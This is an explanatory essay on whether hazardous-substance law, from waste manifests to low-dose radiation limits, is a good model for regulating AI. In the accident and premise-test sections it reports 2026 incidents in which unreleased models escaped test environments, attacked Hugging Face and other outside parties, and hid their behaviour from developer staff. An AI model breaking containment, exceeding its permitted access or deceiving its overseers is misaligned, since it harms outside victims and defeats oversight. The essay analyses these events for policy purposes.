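# Regulating AI as a Hazardous Industry: The Analogy with Toxic Substances and Its Limits

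## How dangerous substances are regulated

Hazardous substance law controls chemicals, wastes and industrial plants that can injure people or damage the environment. In the United States, several agencies share this work. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) deals with chemicals on the market, pollution and waste, while the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) deals with what workers breathe and touch. Some writers on artificial intelligence now treat this body of law as a model. The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, for instance, argues that AI policy can learn from fifty years of American experience with toxic chemicals and radiation. Judging that claim requires knowing how the rules work, which is easiest to see by following a single container through them.

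### One drum of solvent

A factory might clean grease off metal parts with methylene chloride, a volatile liquid that painters also use to strip paint. In Chemical Processing's *EPA's Methylene Chloride Ruling Overturned*, the health advocacy group Toxic-Free Future lists cancer, nerve damage and liver damage among the chemical's effects. The vapour can also kill. When the solvent gets too dirty to use, a worker drains it into a 55-gallon steel drum.

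Some rules apply earlier, while the solvent is still a product. The Toxic Substances Control Act, as amended in 2016, requires EPA to review chemicals and restrict those that pose too great a danger, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA’s Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025) explains. (Other countries' registration laws put more of the burden of proof on the manufacturer.) EPA used this power in 2024 to ban most uses of methylene chloride. A federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, annulled the ban on 15 September 2026, according to National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's Methylene-Chloride Risk-Management Rule Under TSCA* (2026), so the factory can keep buying the solvent.

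Inside the building, OSHA limits workers' exposure to an average of 25 parts of vapour per million parts of air over an eight-hour shift. To get the average, an inspector multiplies each concentration by the hours a worker spent in it, adds up the products and divides by eight. Someone who stands for two hours beside the tank at 80 parts per million and works six hours elsewhere at 5 has an average of (2 × 80 + 6 × 5) / 8, or about 24, just under the limit. The rule that the court struck down, issued by another federal agency, would have cut the limit to 2 parts per million, according to AIHA (2025), an association of workplace-health specialists.

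Once the solvent is in the drum, it is waste and is regulated under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976. Under the federal regulations in eCFR's *Standards Applicable to Generators of Hazardous Waste*, the factory itself must decide whether the waste is hazardous at the point where it arises, before anyone dilutes or mixes it. The factory may rely on what it knows about its own process, but must test the waste if that is not enough. No test is needed here, because EPA lists methylene chloride used in degreasing as a hazardous waste under code F001. According to University of Maryland, Baltimore's *F-Listed Hazardous Waste*, the entry also covers blends that contained at least ten percent of the listed solvents before use.

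A full drum of this liquid weighs a little over 250 kilograms, so four drums a month put the factory over the 1,000-kilogram threshold, above which the strictest duties apply.

Anyone who stores hazardous waste ordinarily needs a permit, but a factory of this size is exempt for 90 days if it meets certain conditions. It must keep the drum closed except when someone adds or removes waste. It must mark the drum with the words "Hazardous Waste", the nature of the danger and the date accumulation began. It must also inspect the storage area at least once a week for leaks and corrosion, and immediately move the contents of any leaking drum to a sound one. If the factory breaks a condition, it loses its exemption and legally becomes a storage site without a permit. EPA can then penalise it for every storage rule it has failed to meet.

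Before a drum of hazardous waste leaves, the factory needs an identification number from EPA and a manifest, a shipping form that names one facility with a permit for this kind of waste. The factory and the driver sign the form, the facility signs it on arrival, and a signed copy goes back to the factory. If no copy has come within 45 days, the factory must contact the haulier or the facility to find out where the drum is. After 60 days without one, it must file an exception report with EPA describing what it did to find the waste. Officials don't have to watch the lorry, because the company that made the waste must notice a missing copy and start the search.

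At the disposal stage, the operator cannot simply bury the drum. For each listed waste, eCFR's *Treatment Standards* sets either a maximum concentration of the harmful ingredients or a required treatment. For solid or sludgy residues of solvents like this one, the maximum is 30 milligrams of methylene chloride per kilogram; for toluene it is 10, and for trichloroethylene 6. If nine tenths of the drum's weight is methylene chloride, the contents start at 900,000 milligrams per kilogram, so treatment has to reduce the concentration by a factor of 30,000, which burning can do. Adding sand to the drum would not count, since the waste rules prohibit dilution as a substitute for treatment.

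If a site where waste is buried later leaks, the federal Superfund law can make companies that sent waste there pay for the clean-up. The list of substances that can trigger this liability is still growing. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs EPA Forever Chemicals Rules* reports that a federal appeals court upheld EPA's decision to add the two most common "forever chemicals", industrial compounds that hardly break down in nature.

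### Hazard, exposure and risk

A hazard is anything with the potential to cause harm, whether or not anyone comes near it. Exposure is the contact through which a hazard reaches people or the environment. Two drums of the same dangerous liquid, one sealed and one with a corroded seam, present the same hazard but differ in exposure. The sealed drum gives off almost nothing, while a worker beside the other breathes vapour all day. Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity, given the actual exposure.

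In its simplest form, the combination is a multiplication. *De-Risking Environmental Law* (Boyd, 2024) formally defines risk as probability times consequence. Suppose a serious leak would poison two workers, and the chance of such a leak within a year is 1 in 10,000 for the sound drum and 1 in 20 for the corroded one. The expected number of poisonings a year is then 0.0002 for the sound drum and 0.1 for the corroded one, which is five hundred times as many, even though the contents are the same. Most of the rules above, including those on closed lids, weekly inspections and vapour limits, reduce exposure without changing the hazard, and only the treatment standard destroys the hazard itself.

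Not everyone uses "risk" and "hazard" this way. Wynne (1987), in *Risk Management and Hazardous Waste*, held that both words are fundamentally ambiguous, because people with different interests in a waste site use them to define different problems. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* reproduces a passage in which the risk-communication expert Peter Sandman uses "hazard" for what the experts call risk, magnitude times probability, and then defines risk as hazard plus public outrage. He had a serious point, that officials who dismiss public anger lose the trust they need, but mixing his definitions with the usual ones will cause confusion.

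### The Red Book

By the early 1980s, American agencies were producing very different estimates of risk from the same studies, and both industry and public-interest groups were suing them. Congress and the Food and Drug Administration had the National Academy of Sciences study the problem. The Academy's National Research Council published the resulting report, known as the Red Book, in 1983. It divided the estimation of risk into four steps.

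Hazard identification determines whether the substance can cause a given harm, such as whether methylene chloride can cause cancer. Dose-response assessment estimates how the probability or severity of the harm changes with the amount. Scientists still disagree about this step because they must often guess the effects of small doses from those of large ones. Exposure assessment establishes how much of the substance people take in, which for the factory means finding the hours and concentrations of exposure in each job. Risk characterization combines these results to describe how much harm to expect, among whom, and with how much certainty.

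The Red Book also separated risk assessment, which covers these four steps, from risk management, the decision about what to do. A toxicologist can estimate how many extra cancers a vapour limit of 25 parts per million would permit, but whether that number is acceptable is a political question. Without this separation, officials can skew an assessment towards the policy they already want, or present a policy choice as a scientific conclusion.

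In practice, it is hard to keep risk assessment separate from policy. National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* (2026) describes how EPA assessed methylene chloride twice. In 2020, the agency examined 53 uses separately, assumed that workers wore adequate protective equipment, and found an unreasonable risk in 47 of them. In 2022, under a new administration, it issued a single determination for the chemical as a whole and disregarded protective equipment. Whether workers wear such equipment seems to be a factual question about exposure, and so part of assessment, but EPA changed its approach because of a new policy about what to assume. The Fifth Circuit rejected both the single determination and the assumption that workers go unprotected where protective equipment is common.

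Boyd goes further and argues that formal risk assessment has mostly held agencies back by turning political disputes into endless disputes about method. His examples are hard to dismiss. EPA's reassessment of the cancer risk from dioxin, for instance, has gone on for more than thirty years, with estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand. But dropping risk assessment would not necessarily let an agency act faster. Judges overturned the methylene chloride rule partly because they found the assessment behind it inadequate, and a rule with no assessment would presumably have fared worse.

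### The toolbox

Regulators have six main kinds of tool for dealing with a hazard. Each works only if the hazard has certain properties, which people don't usually state when the hazard is a drum of toxic chemicals.

| Tool | Example | What it assumes about the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Proof before marketing | Safety data on a new chemical before its first sale | Tests can reveal the danger in advance, and the product stays as it was when someone tested it |
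| Permits and limits | 25 parts per million of vapour; a storage permit | Harm depends on an amount that instruments can measure at a known place |
| Tracking | The waste manifest | The hazard is an object that sits in one place at a time and passes through few hands |
| Taxes and liability | Payment for cleaning up a waste site | Someone can put a price on the harm, trace it to a producer and collect the money |
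| Accident prevention | Safety plans for a chemical plant | Engineers can foresee most of the ways in which the plant may fail |
| Bans | The prohibition of a solvent | Inspectors can recognise the thing, and users can find a substitute or do without |

The assumptions sometimes fail even for chemicals, as the one about substitutes did for trichloroethylene (TCE), another degreasing solvent. Bans on useful substances tend to be phased in with exceptions. EPA prohibited all uses of TCE in December 2024 but let some continue for several years under workplace controls, and AIHA's *Another Postponement for TCE Requirements* (2026) reports that the agency has again postponed some of the provisions on those exemptions.

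### Frontier models and their harms

The AI systems at issue are mostly frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. Such a model can write programs, answer chemistry questions or draft a contract, although nobody built it specifically for any of these jobs. Companies also connect models to software tools that let them run programs, send messages or move files with little human supervision.

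An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights, which are close to random at the start of training. The developer runs text and other data through the model, compares its output with the right answer, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The final weights contain whatever the model has learned, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Unlike taking a drum of chemicals, copying a model leaves the original in place.

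Training compute is the total amount of calculation that goes into this process, in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications of two numbers. For the commonest designs engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens in the training data)

A token is a word or a piece of one. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations. Developers can calculate this number before training begins, which makes it attractive to regulators, but it measures the computation used to train a model and only roughly indicates what the model can do.

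For that they need a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, including dangerous things. A tester might give the model a practice computer network, ask it to break in, and count how often it succeeds. In the drum example, the closest equivalent is hazard identification. A high score means that the model could help an attacker, but it does not measure exposure, which depends on how many attackers have access to the model and what defences they would meet.

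The harms that people fear from AI fall roughly into three groups. Some are gradual and widespread. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* gives the example of recruitment software that consistently ranks certain applicants a little lower. No single ranking looks like an injury, but over thousands of vacancies the same people lose out. Other harms are accidental, as when a model with access to a hospital's computers deletes patient records during a routine task. These harms are sudden and happen at a specific place and time, and investigators can reconstruct them as they would a fire at a chemical plant. Catastrophic harms affect a whole society or more, for example if a model helped someone make a biological weapon, or if people lost control of AI systems and could not regain it.

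A waste officer can look up spent solvent in a list and find the rules for it. AI harms can also be sorted into categories, but those categories can't be used to classify AI products, because the same frontier model could rank job applicants, delete records and help someone build a weapon.

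## What the comparison with toxic substances claims

People who want AI regulated like a toxic substance make different claims. The contamination claim is that AI is spreading through society before anyone knows what harm it does, as asbestos did. The accident claim is that an AI company is like a chemical plant, from which something dangerous can escape. The cost claim is that AI companies, like polluters, leave strangers to pay for the damage. These claims concern different harms and support different rules. Evidence for one may have no bearing on the others, just as an explosion at a factory doesn't show that its products slowly poison the people who buy them.

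### Contamination

Builders used asbestos for decades because it was cheap and did not burn, and people who had breathed its fibres developed cancer many years later. *What if healthcare AI is the next asbestos?* (Mathias, 2019) reports that Jonathan Zittrain, a professor at Harvard Law School, applied the example to AI at a precision medicine conference in Boston on 18 June 2019. The Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard research centre that he directed, quotes him as saying, "I think of machine learning kind of as asbestos." His reasons were that machine learning turns up everywhere without anyone having deliberately installed it, and that its bad effects may appear only when it is too late to remove it all.

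He had medical harms in mind, and they were fairly modest by the standards of today's debate. According to Harvard Gazette's *AI revolution in medicine* (2020), he was talking about health-care AI "done wrong", and he pointed out how easily image software is fooled. MIT students had changed a few pixels in a picture of a cat, and Google's software then identified it as guacamole with 100 percent certainty. A hospital that relied on similar software could misread scans for years before anyone noticed. He gave this as a warning and did not propose a rule.

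Two essays from 2026 make proposals. One of them, *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, compares AI with PFAS, industrial compounds whose toxicity a manufacturer discovered long before the public did. Its examples of harm include facial recognition by police, AI companions aimed at children, fake intimate images of real people, and small disadvantages that add up over time. Drawing on environmental health regulation, the essay proposes that people outside the industry help decide how to measure harm and that officials decide openly how much risk is acceptable. It also recommends studying toxic torts, which are lawsuits over injuries from harmful substances, because courts in those cases have had to deal with illnesses that nobody can trace to a single exposure.

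The other essay, Just Security's *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?*, raises concerns about graduates who cannot write without AI, and about psychosis and suicide among users. It reports that almost 65 percent of Americans do not recognise when they are using AI, so consumers can hardly limit its spread by refusing to buy it. The essay recommends public education, partly through libraries, and rules like the European Union's, which are stricter for riskier uses.

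The history of plastics is good evidence for acting early. Scientists noticed plastic debris in the Sargasso Sea in 1972, yet the American national strategy against plastic pollution dates from 2024 and is not binding. This history is much weaker evidence for sorting uses into levels of risk, the proposed remedy, since the essay gives no example of a country that brought plastics under control that way.

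The asbestos comparison can support opposite predictions. The writer Cory Doctorow, in *AI companies will fail. We can salvage something from the wreckage*, calls AI the asbestos in the walls of technological society. Futurism's *Cory Doctorow Says the AI Industry Is About to Collapse* explains that he means the harm done when employers dismiss people and hand their work to AI that cannot do it. Zittrain feared that AI would be too hard to remove, whereas Doctorow expects most of the models to disappear when investors stop paying for the data centres, long after the dismissed workers have gone. He wants to burst the investment bubble, and no safety rule would do that.

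### Accident

The accident claim became much more concrete in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said that an unreleased model had broken out of its closed environment during a test of its hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, which provides infrastructure for AI. Hindustan Times' *Should AI labs be treated like the owners of dangerous animals?* describes this and several similar cases. Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed attacks by its own models a week later. In August the AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported that one assessment of the two companies' latest systems had led to 19 attacks on people and organisations that were not part of the test.

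Like a chemical leak, an escape of this kind has a date, an operator and a victim, whereas the harm from biased or unreliable software has no obvious beginning. An escape can also happen before there is any product. Several heads of AI companies have proposed that developers test their models and hold back the unsafe ones, but Hindustan Times points out that the attacks took place during such tests.

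Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, explicitly compare AI with chemical plants. In a passage reproduced in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they write that when a plant explodes or a plane crashes, government investigators arrive with legal power to demand evidence. But as far as they knew, everyone who examined the attack on Hugging Face did so with OpenAI's consent. They want Congress to create an investigating body with power to compel documents and testimony, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, recommends learning from the nuclear industry instead.

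Such a body would need an incident to investigate, and recruitment software that ranks some applicants slightly too low never produces one. However well the events of 2026 support the accident claim, it therefore does not help with most of the harms described in the essays on plastics and forever chemicals.

### Costs left to others

Hugging Face had neither built OpenAI's model nor agreed to take part in its test, but it had to deal with the attack. In economics, an externality is a cost that an activity imposes on others and that its price does not include. Pollution is the standard example. Rune Kvist, whose company insures AI firms, told Hindustan Times that American hacking law depends on intention, so there may have been no crime if no human meant to hack anyone. Victims' ability to sue is also limited. Kvist calls it "unacceptable" that harm has occurred and nobody is responsible for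 it. Gabe Weil, also of the Institute for Law & AI, proposes strict liability, a duty to pay for harm whether or not the defendant was careless. Keepers of dangerous animals have long had this duty, which explains the article's title.

People also speak of pollution when they complain about "slop", the mass of poor AI-generated text and pictures online. *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent research, notes that academics have hardly studied how this metaphor affects people's ideas about solutions. The two uses differ in what remedies are practical, because a court can order one company to pay another for a break-in but would struggle to compensate millions of readers who each lost a few minutes to worthless search results.

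The cost claim and the accident claim can rest on the same event and still lead to different policies. The cost claim supports liability, which leaves the decision to the developer, who may keep running dangerous tests if paying for the damage is cheaper than preventing it. The accident claim supports measures to prevent further escapes, which compensation alone may not do.

### Testing the argument premise by premise

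An argument from toxic substances to a rule for AI can be written out in three lines:

1. Tool T works for hazard A because A has features F.
2. AI has features F.
3. So T will work for AI.

The manifest that accompanies hazardous waste works because a drum is in one place at a time and few people handle it, so a signature on arrival shows that the waste is no longer anywhere else. A legislator might propose a similar form for model weights, which a company would sign whenever it received a model from a developer.

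The argument for tracking model weights with a manifest, as is done for spent solvent, fails because copying weights leaves the original where it was. A signed manifest would show that one copy had arrived, but the sender would learn nothing about any others. The fact that solvent is poisonous and weights are not does not affect the argument, since much the same system would track ordinary parcels.

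The manifest might still suit the advanced chips on which developers train their models, since a chip, like a drum, can only be in one place at a time. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes several proposals to control the supply of these chips the way governments control the material for nuclear bombs.

A difference between AI and toxic substances may undermine the comparison for one regulatory tool but not another. The essay on forever chemicals concedes that the set of chemicals is reasonably finite, while AI models keep multiplying and small changes can alter how safe they are. This would be a serious problem for an AI version of EPA's list of hazardous wastes, because an entry on EPA's list is useful only if the methylene chloride in one drum behaves like the methylene chloride in the next. It hardly matters for the Red Book's separation of risk assessment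 from risk management, which is useful wherever the science is uncertain and somebody has a stake in the answer, however many products there are.

Premise 1 can also fail. Anyone proposing a voluntary national strategy for AI, modeled on the one for plastics, would first have to show that the plastics strategy worked, and plastic production is still rising. Even where a tool did work, people can be wrong about why, and then they look for the wrong features in AI.

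The usual problem with premise 2 is that "AI" covers very different products. *How should AI be regulated?* considers the model of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves a drug only if trials show sufficiently small harms and sufficiently large benefits, but doubts that it could work for AI because most AI products have diffuse effects and uses that do not fit into a trial. That seems right for a frontier model, which one person uses to write contracts and another to write programs, but not for software that only looks for tumours in chest scans. A trial of that software could compare patients whose doctors used it with patients whose doctors did not.

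Regulatory tools can fail even when lawmakers move them from one kind of AI to another. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, argue that many existing rules grew out of concerns about predictive AI and contain assumptions about it. Some of these assumptions no longer hold for generative AI, which produces text and images, but policymakers still try to cover both with one set of rules. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, similarly conclude that an intervention is likely to work better the more precisely policymakers identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. So premise 2 should name a kind of system, a harm and a responsible party before anyone judges whether it is true.

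The argument can also fail less obviously if the list of features omits a property that all chemicals share and nobody thinks to write down. Passivity may be one such property, since chemicals do not take steps to mislead inspectors. In the Hugging Face case, Arnold and Llerena write, the AI agents took steps to hide their behaviour from OpenAI's staff. The features F should therefore include passivity for any tool that relies on inspection. Pathogens are a closer comparison in this respect because they spread by themselves, though they do not deceive inspectors on purpose.

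Passing the test shows that a tool would work, not that a government ought to use it. The essay on forever chemicals notes that restricting systems which produce text and other content raises questions of free expression that don't arise for industrial chemicals. People also want AI, whereas they don't want waste. A legislature could accept all three lines of the argument and still decide that the tool's drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

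### What the surveys of analogies found

Toxic substances are only one of many models for regulating AI. Goodman's *Regulatory Analogies, LLMs, and Generative AI* compares four. Some people want AI regulated like nuclear weapons because of catastrophic risk, especially from the most capable systems. Others compare it to consumer products, which pose a range of risks to users, to medicines, which must pass strict checks before release, or to environmental pollution, which the law addresses with a variety of tools. Goodman concludes that AI law will have to borrow from many precedents without committing to any of them. The premise test leads to much the same conclusion, since each regulatory tool depends on particular features of what it regulates, and a frontier model may share some of those features with a bomb and others with a medicine.

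*AI is Like…* (Maas, 2023) collects 55 analogies for AI, including "brain", "slave" and "the new electricity". Two of them compare AI to a pollutant. "Environmental pollutant" refers to AI's energy use and supply chains, and "societal pollutant" to the damage AI does to the reliability of online information. Neither involves a toxic substance escaping from an industrial plant, which suggests that people use the word "pollutant" loosely.

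Maas mainly argues that an analogy influences which problems lawmakers notice. Calling AI a product, for example, directs them to product safety law, which may miss risks that arise while a company is still developing a system. The July attack illustrates this kind of risk, since nobody outside OpenAI could buy the model that carried it out. But the influence has limits. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, people who read a description of crime as a "beast" tended to recommend tougher policing, while people who read of a "virus" gave more weight to public-health-style measures. Most of the "virus" readers still preferred policing, though by a smaller majority.

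He also warns that definitions can stop serving their purpose. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" above fixed thresholds, which assumed the technology would change far more slowly than it did. In the premise test, premise 2 can therefore be true when a law passes and false a few years later.

Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, raises a more general worry about risk regulation, the approach American and European lawmakers have mostly taken to AI. She argues that it brings "policy baggage", meaning tools and problems from the fields where it developed. It tends to assume that people will use the technology, and so tries to fix it without asking whether they should use it at all. It works best on quantifiable harms, can present policy decisions as technical ones, and usually does not compensate the injured.

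What the baggage contains depends on where the rules come from. Kaminski distinguishes at least four sources:

- the heavily quantitative risk assessment that American agencies developed between the 1960s and the 1980s, to which the Red Book belongs
- democratic oversight, as under the National Environmental Policy Act
- a British approach, in which regulators spend their effort where the risk is greatest
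- companies' internal risk management, as in the standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology

Two politicians may both call for "risk-based" rules when one wants a binding numerical limit on companies and the other wants a procedure that companies run themselves.

Her criticism is strongest against the light version of risk regulation that she finds in current AI laws and proposals. Chemical law also includes bans and a duty to pay for cleaning up waste sites, so a legislator who copied all of it would avoid part of the problem. But Superfund pays for cleaning up land and does not compensate people who have fallen ill, who must go to court themselves. Anyone using the chemical rules as a model for helping people harmed by AI would have to add a way to compensate them.

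### Whose interests an analogy serves

According to the essay on forever chemicals, anyone who picks an analogy for AI is also taking a side on who should control it. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons suggests arms control and a small circle of experts with security clearance. Comparing it to electricity suggests that governments should build infrastructure and not get in the way, and comparing it to social media suggests content rules. People may decide whom they want in charge first and find the analogy afterwards. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) makes a similar accusation about the Hugging Face breach, arguing that self-serving hype steers regulators toward the wrong fixes.

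Analogies can mislead honest people too. AEI (2025), a think tank in Washington, cites psychological research on attribute substitution, in which someone faced with a hard question answers an easier one without noticing. Regulators did something similar, in its view, when they treated new broadband networks as though they were the old telephone monopolies. (This warning is itself a lesson drawn from an older technology.)

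*Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, published in The Regulatory Review, summarizes Maas's work as finding that regulators and courts probably have no option but to compare AI with earlier technologies. Judges in common law countries decide new cases by asking which old ones they resemble. In lawsuits over AI image generators, for instance, the artists' side calls the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of pictures, while critics of that description compare them to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a work. A judge who distrusts both comparisons still has to decide whether the companies infringed copyright.

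Hatz adds that an analogy can be useful even when the two things compared are not very similar. She reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI and found that many of the lessons did not depend on close similarity. One concerns the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, by one account because it saw the plan as an attempt to secure American dominance, and AI treaties that lock in one country's lead may fail for the same reason. This lesson depends on how rival governments behave, so it would hold even if AI had nothing else in common with nuclear weapons.

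The reply is convincing on whether to use analogies at all. A bad motive also does not make a premise false. A large developer might favour an expensive licence because smaller rivals could not afford one, and the argument for the licence might still be sound. The objection still applies to how analogies are selected, because the premise test examines only those that somebody has proposed, and well-funded companies can propose a great many.

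Maas suggests asking which other comparisons were available and what the chosen one hides. For the attack on Hugging Face, comparing AI to a chemical plant suggests a need for investigators with legal powers, while comparing it to a dangerous animal suggests compensating the victim. Comparing it to a consumer product suggests almost no response, because OpenAI had not yet sold the model to anyone.

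## Measuring the danger

Many chemical rules set a numerical limit, such as 25 parts of methylene chloride vapour per million parts of air. A similar rule for AI would also need a numerical limit, and someone would have to decide what to measure. Toxicologists have a standard method for deriving a limit from an experiment, which shows what an AI regulator would need to be able to measure.

### How toxicologists set a safe dose

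Suppose a laboratory feeds groups of rats 1, 10 or 100 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight every day, and gives another group none. The rats on 100 milligrams develop liver damage, while the others stay healthy. The highest dose without an observed harmful effect is then 10 milligrams. People may be more sensitive than rats, so the toxicologist divides this by 10. Some people are also more sensitive than others, so she divides by 10 again:

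10 / (10 × 10) = 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day

For a 70-kilogram adult, that is 7 milligrams a day. Agencies often divide by another factor when the animal studies were short or incomplete.

The result is less precise than it looks. If the laboratory had also tested 50 milligrams and found no harm, the calculated safe dose would have been five times as high. Small groups also miss rare effects. If a dose injures one rat in twenty, a group of ten will include no injured rats about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6), and the dose will appear harmless. The factors of 10 are conventions that toxicologists seldom recalculate for each chemical.

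The calculation also assumes a threshold, a dose below which the chemical does no harm. That is reasonable for many kinds of poisoning, because the body can excrete small amounts or repair the damage they do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies the same principle to radiation's effects on the skin. Its July 2026 proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, explains that the agency sets the skin limit a margin below the dose at which damage begins, but does not think it can do the same for cancer.

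### Two lines through the same data

Suppose researchers study people who received 500 or 1,000 units of a carcinogen and count the cancer deaths above the usual rate. One scientist fits a straight line through zero, so that extra deaths per 1,000 people equal 0.1 × dose. Another assumes that doses below 50 units cause no extra deaths and fits 0.105 × (dose − 50) above that threshold.

| Dose | Extra deaths observed per 1,000 | Linear model | Threshold model |
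|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 500 | 49 | 50 | 47 |
| 20 | no data | 2 | 0 |

The linear and threshold models both fit the data. In a study of 2,000 people, chance alone typically moves the death rate by about 9 per 1,000, so researchers could not distinguish a rate of 50 per 1,000 from a rate of 47. But if a million people receive 20 units each, the linear model predicts 2,000 extra deaths and the threshold model predicts none.

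More data at low doses would settle the matter in principle. About 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, according to the figure the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses, so researchers would have to detect a rise from 200 deaths per 1,000 to 202. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it, they would need more than 600,000 people who had received the dose and as many who had not. The two groups would also need similar smoking and eating habits, since a small difference could easily produce two extra deaths per 1,000.

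A regulator who can't wait for such a study has to pick a default, which determines whether the 2,000 deaths appear in the assessment. Under a linear default no dose is safe, so someone must also decide how much risk to accept. In 1991 the NRC set its limit for workers so that their risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer roughly matched the risk of death in other industries. Congress had been much stricter about food. As *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* recounts, the Delaney Clause of 1958 prohibited any additive that caused cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. When officials used it against artificial sweeteners, critics objected that the test rats had eaten unrealistic amounts.

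### The American dispute over low-dose radiation

Radiation protection has used the linear no-threshold model since the 1950s. Much of the evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombs, whose cancer risk rises in proportion to dose from about 100 milligray upwards. Below that, ordinary variation in cancer rates hides any effect. Because the model implies that even a small dose may do some harm, operators must keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when it is already under the legal limit.

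On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, part of a plan to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. It required the NRC to reconsider the linear model and ALARA. The essay on forever chemicals criticizes the order for citing no new evidence. It also says the order instructed the NRC to adopt "determinate" (threshold-based) limits, but the passage the NRC quotes only required the agency to "specifically consider" them.

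The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered alternatives to the linear model and decided against them. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the proposed rule, published on 15 July 2026, keeps the linear model because no alternative has scientific consensus behind it. One argument against a threshold is that cells would have to repair damaged DNA perfectly at low doses. The NRC also cites a 2020 analysis, which concluded that any threshold for cancer could be no higher than 1 rem. Workers may currently receive 5 rem a year, so a limit set at that threshold would be stricter than the present one, which is presumably not what the order's supporters intended.

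Instead, the NRC proposes to abolish ALARA. It argues that "reasonably" has lost its meaning because people came to expect every available dose reduction regardless of cost. The replacement would require operators to take more precautions as doses approach the limit. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says in KIRO 7's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety practice*, "We're just removing the ambiguity." The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objects that the agency weakened the protection even though it had confirmed the science.

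The critics have a point. An operator whose workers receive low doses would no longer have a general duty to reduce them further, much as if doses below some threshold were harmless. In the Red Book's terms, the order challenged an assumption in risk assessment, and the agency responded by changing risk management. The NRC expects its proposal to save the industry about $9.5 million a year, which is very little for a country that wants another 300 gigawatts of nuclear power.

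The public could comment until 31 August 2026. The American Institute of Physics reported that speakers at a meeting expected final rules in November, and that the Department of Energy had already dropped ALARA for its own reactors. The NRC published a final rule under the same order on 3 November, but it deals with hearings in licensing disputes, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The linear model remains the official default for now.

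### Training compute as a dose

Scientists on both sides of the radiation dispute agree on what a dose is. For AI, the measure usually proposed is training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must then test it for dangers and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶ operations. The model from the earlier example, with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training data, took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is below both thresholds. With 17 trillion tokens, it would have exceeded the European threshold.

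European chemical law also has thresholds, measured in tonnes. A company that makes or imports a tonne of a substance in a year must register it, and at ten tonnes it must also assess the substance's safety. At 100 and 1,000 tonnes, the law requires longer and more expensive tests. Like the compute thresholds, these figures determine who has to investigate and how thoroughly. They are not safe doses, and a company may lawfully sell 5,000 tonnes. The two kinds of law are therefore more alike than the word "dose" would suggest.

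Tonnage and training compute are proxies for different things, however. Tonnage is a rough guide to exposure, because people are more likely to come into contact with a substance that factories produce in bulk, but it doesn't measure how poisonous the substance is. Models trained with more compute can generally do more, so training compute is a rough guide to hazard. It doesn't measure exposure, because a model takes the same compute to train whether it stays in the laboratory or has a hundred million users. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, mention the number of users as another possible threshold, which would be closer to tonnage.

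Compute becomes a less reliable guide to hazard over time. A tonne of methylene chloride is as toxic now as it was in 1990, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in four years, and Californian law would no longer cover it, despite it being just as capable.

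A finished model can also become more dangerous without further training. Its owner might connect it to software that runs programs or searches scientific databases, or let it work longer on each answer. These changes don't alter the model's weights or its recorded training compute.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a special purpose, adds very little compute. By the rule of thumb, training the same 100-billion-weight model on another 100 million tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the original amount. That can be enough to give it a new speciality or to remove its habit of refusing dangerous requests. Wang and colleagues note that people can fine-tune a model without knowing how it was built, and that its builders may not know what others later do with it. They conclude that regulators like compute and model size because they are easy to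 define and measure, although both are often poor indicators of harm. In their view, regulators should use such proxies sparingly and look mainly at what people do with AI.

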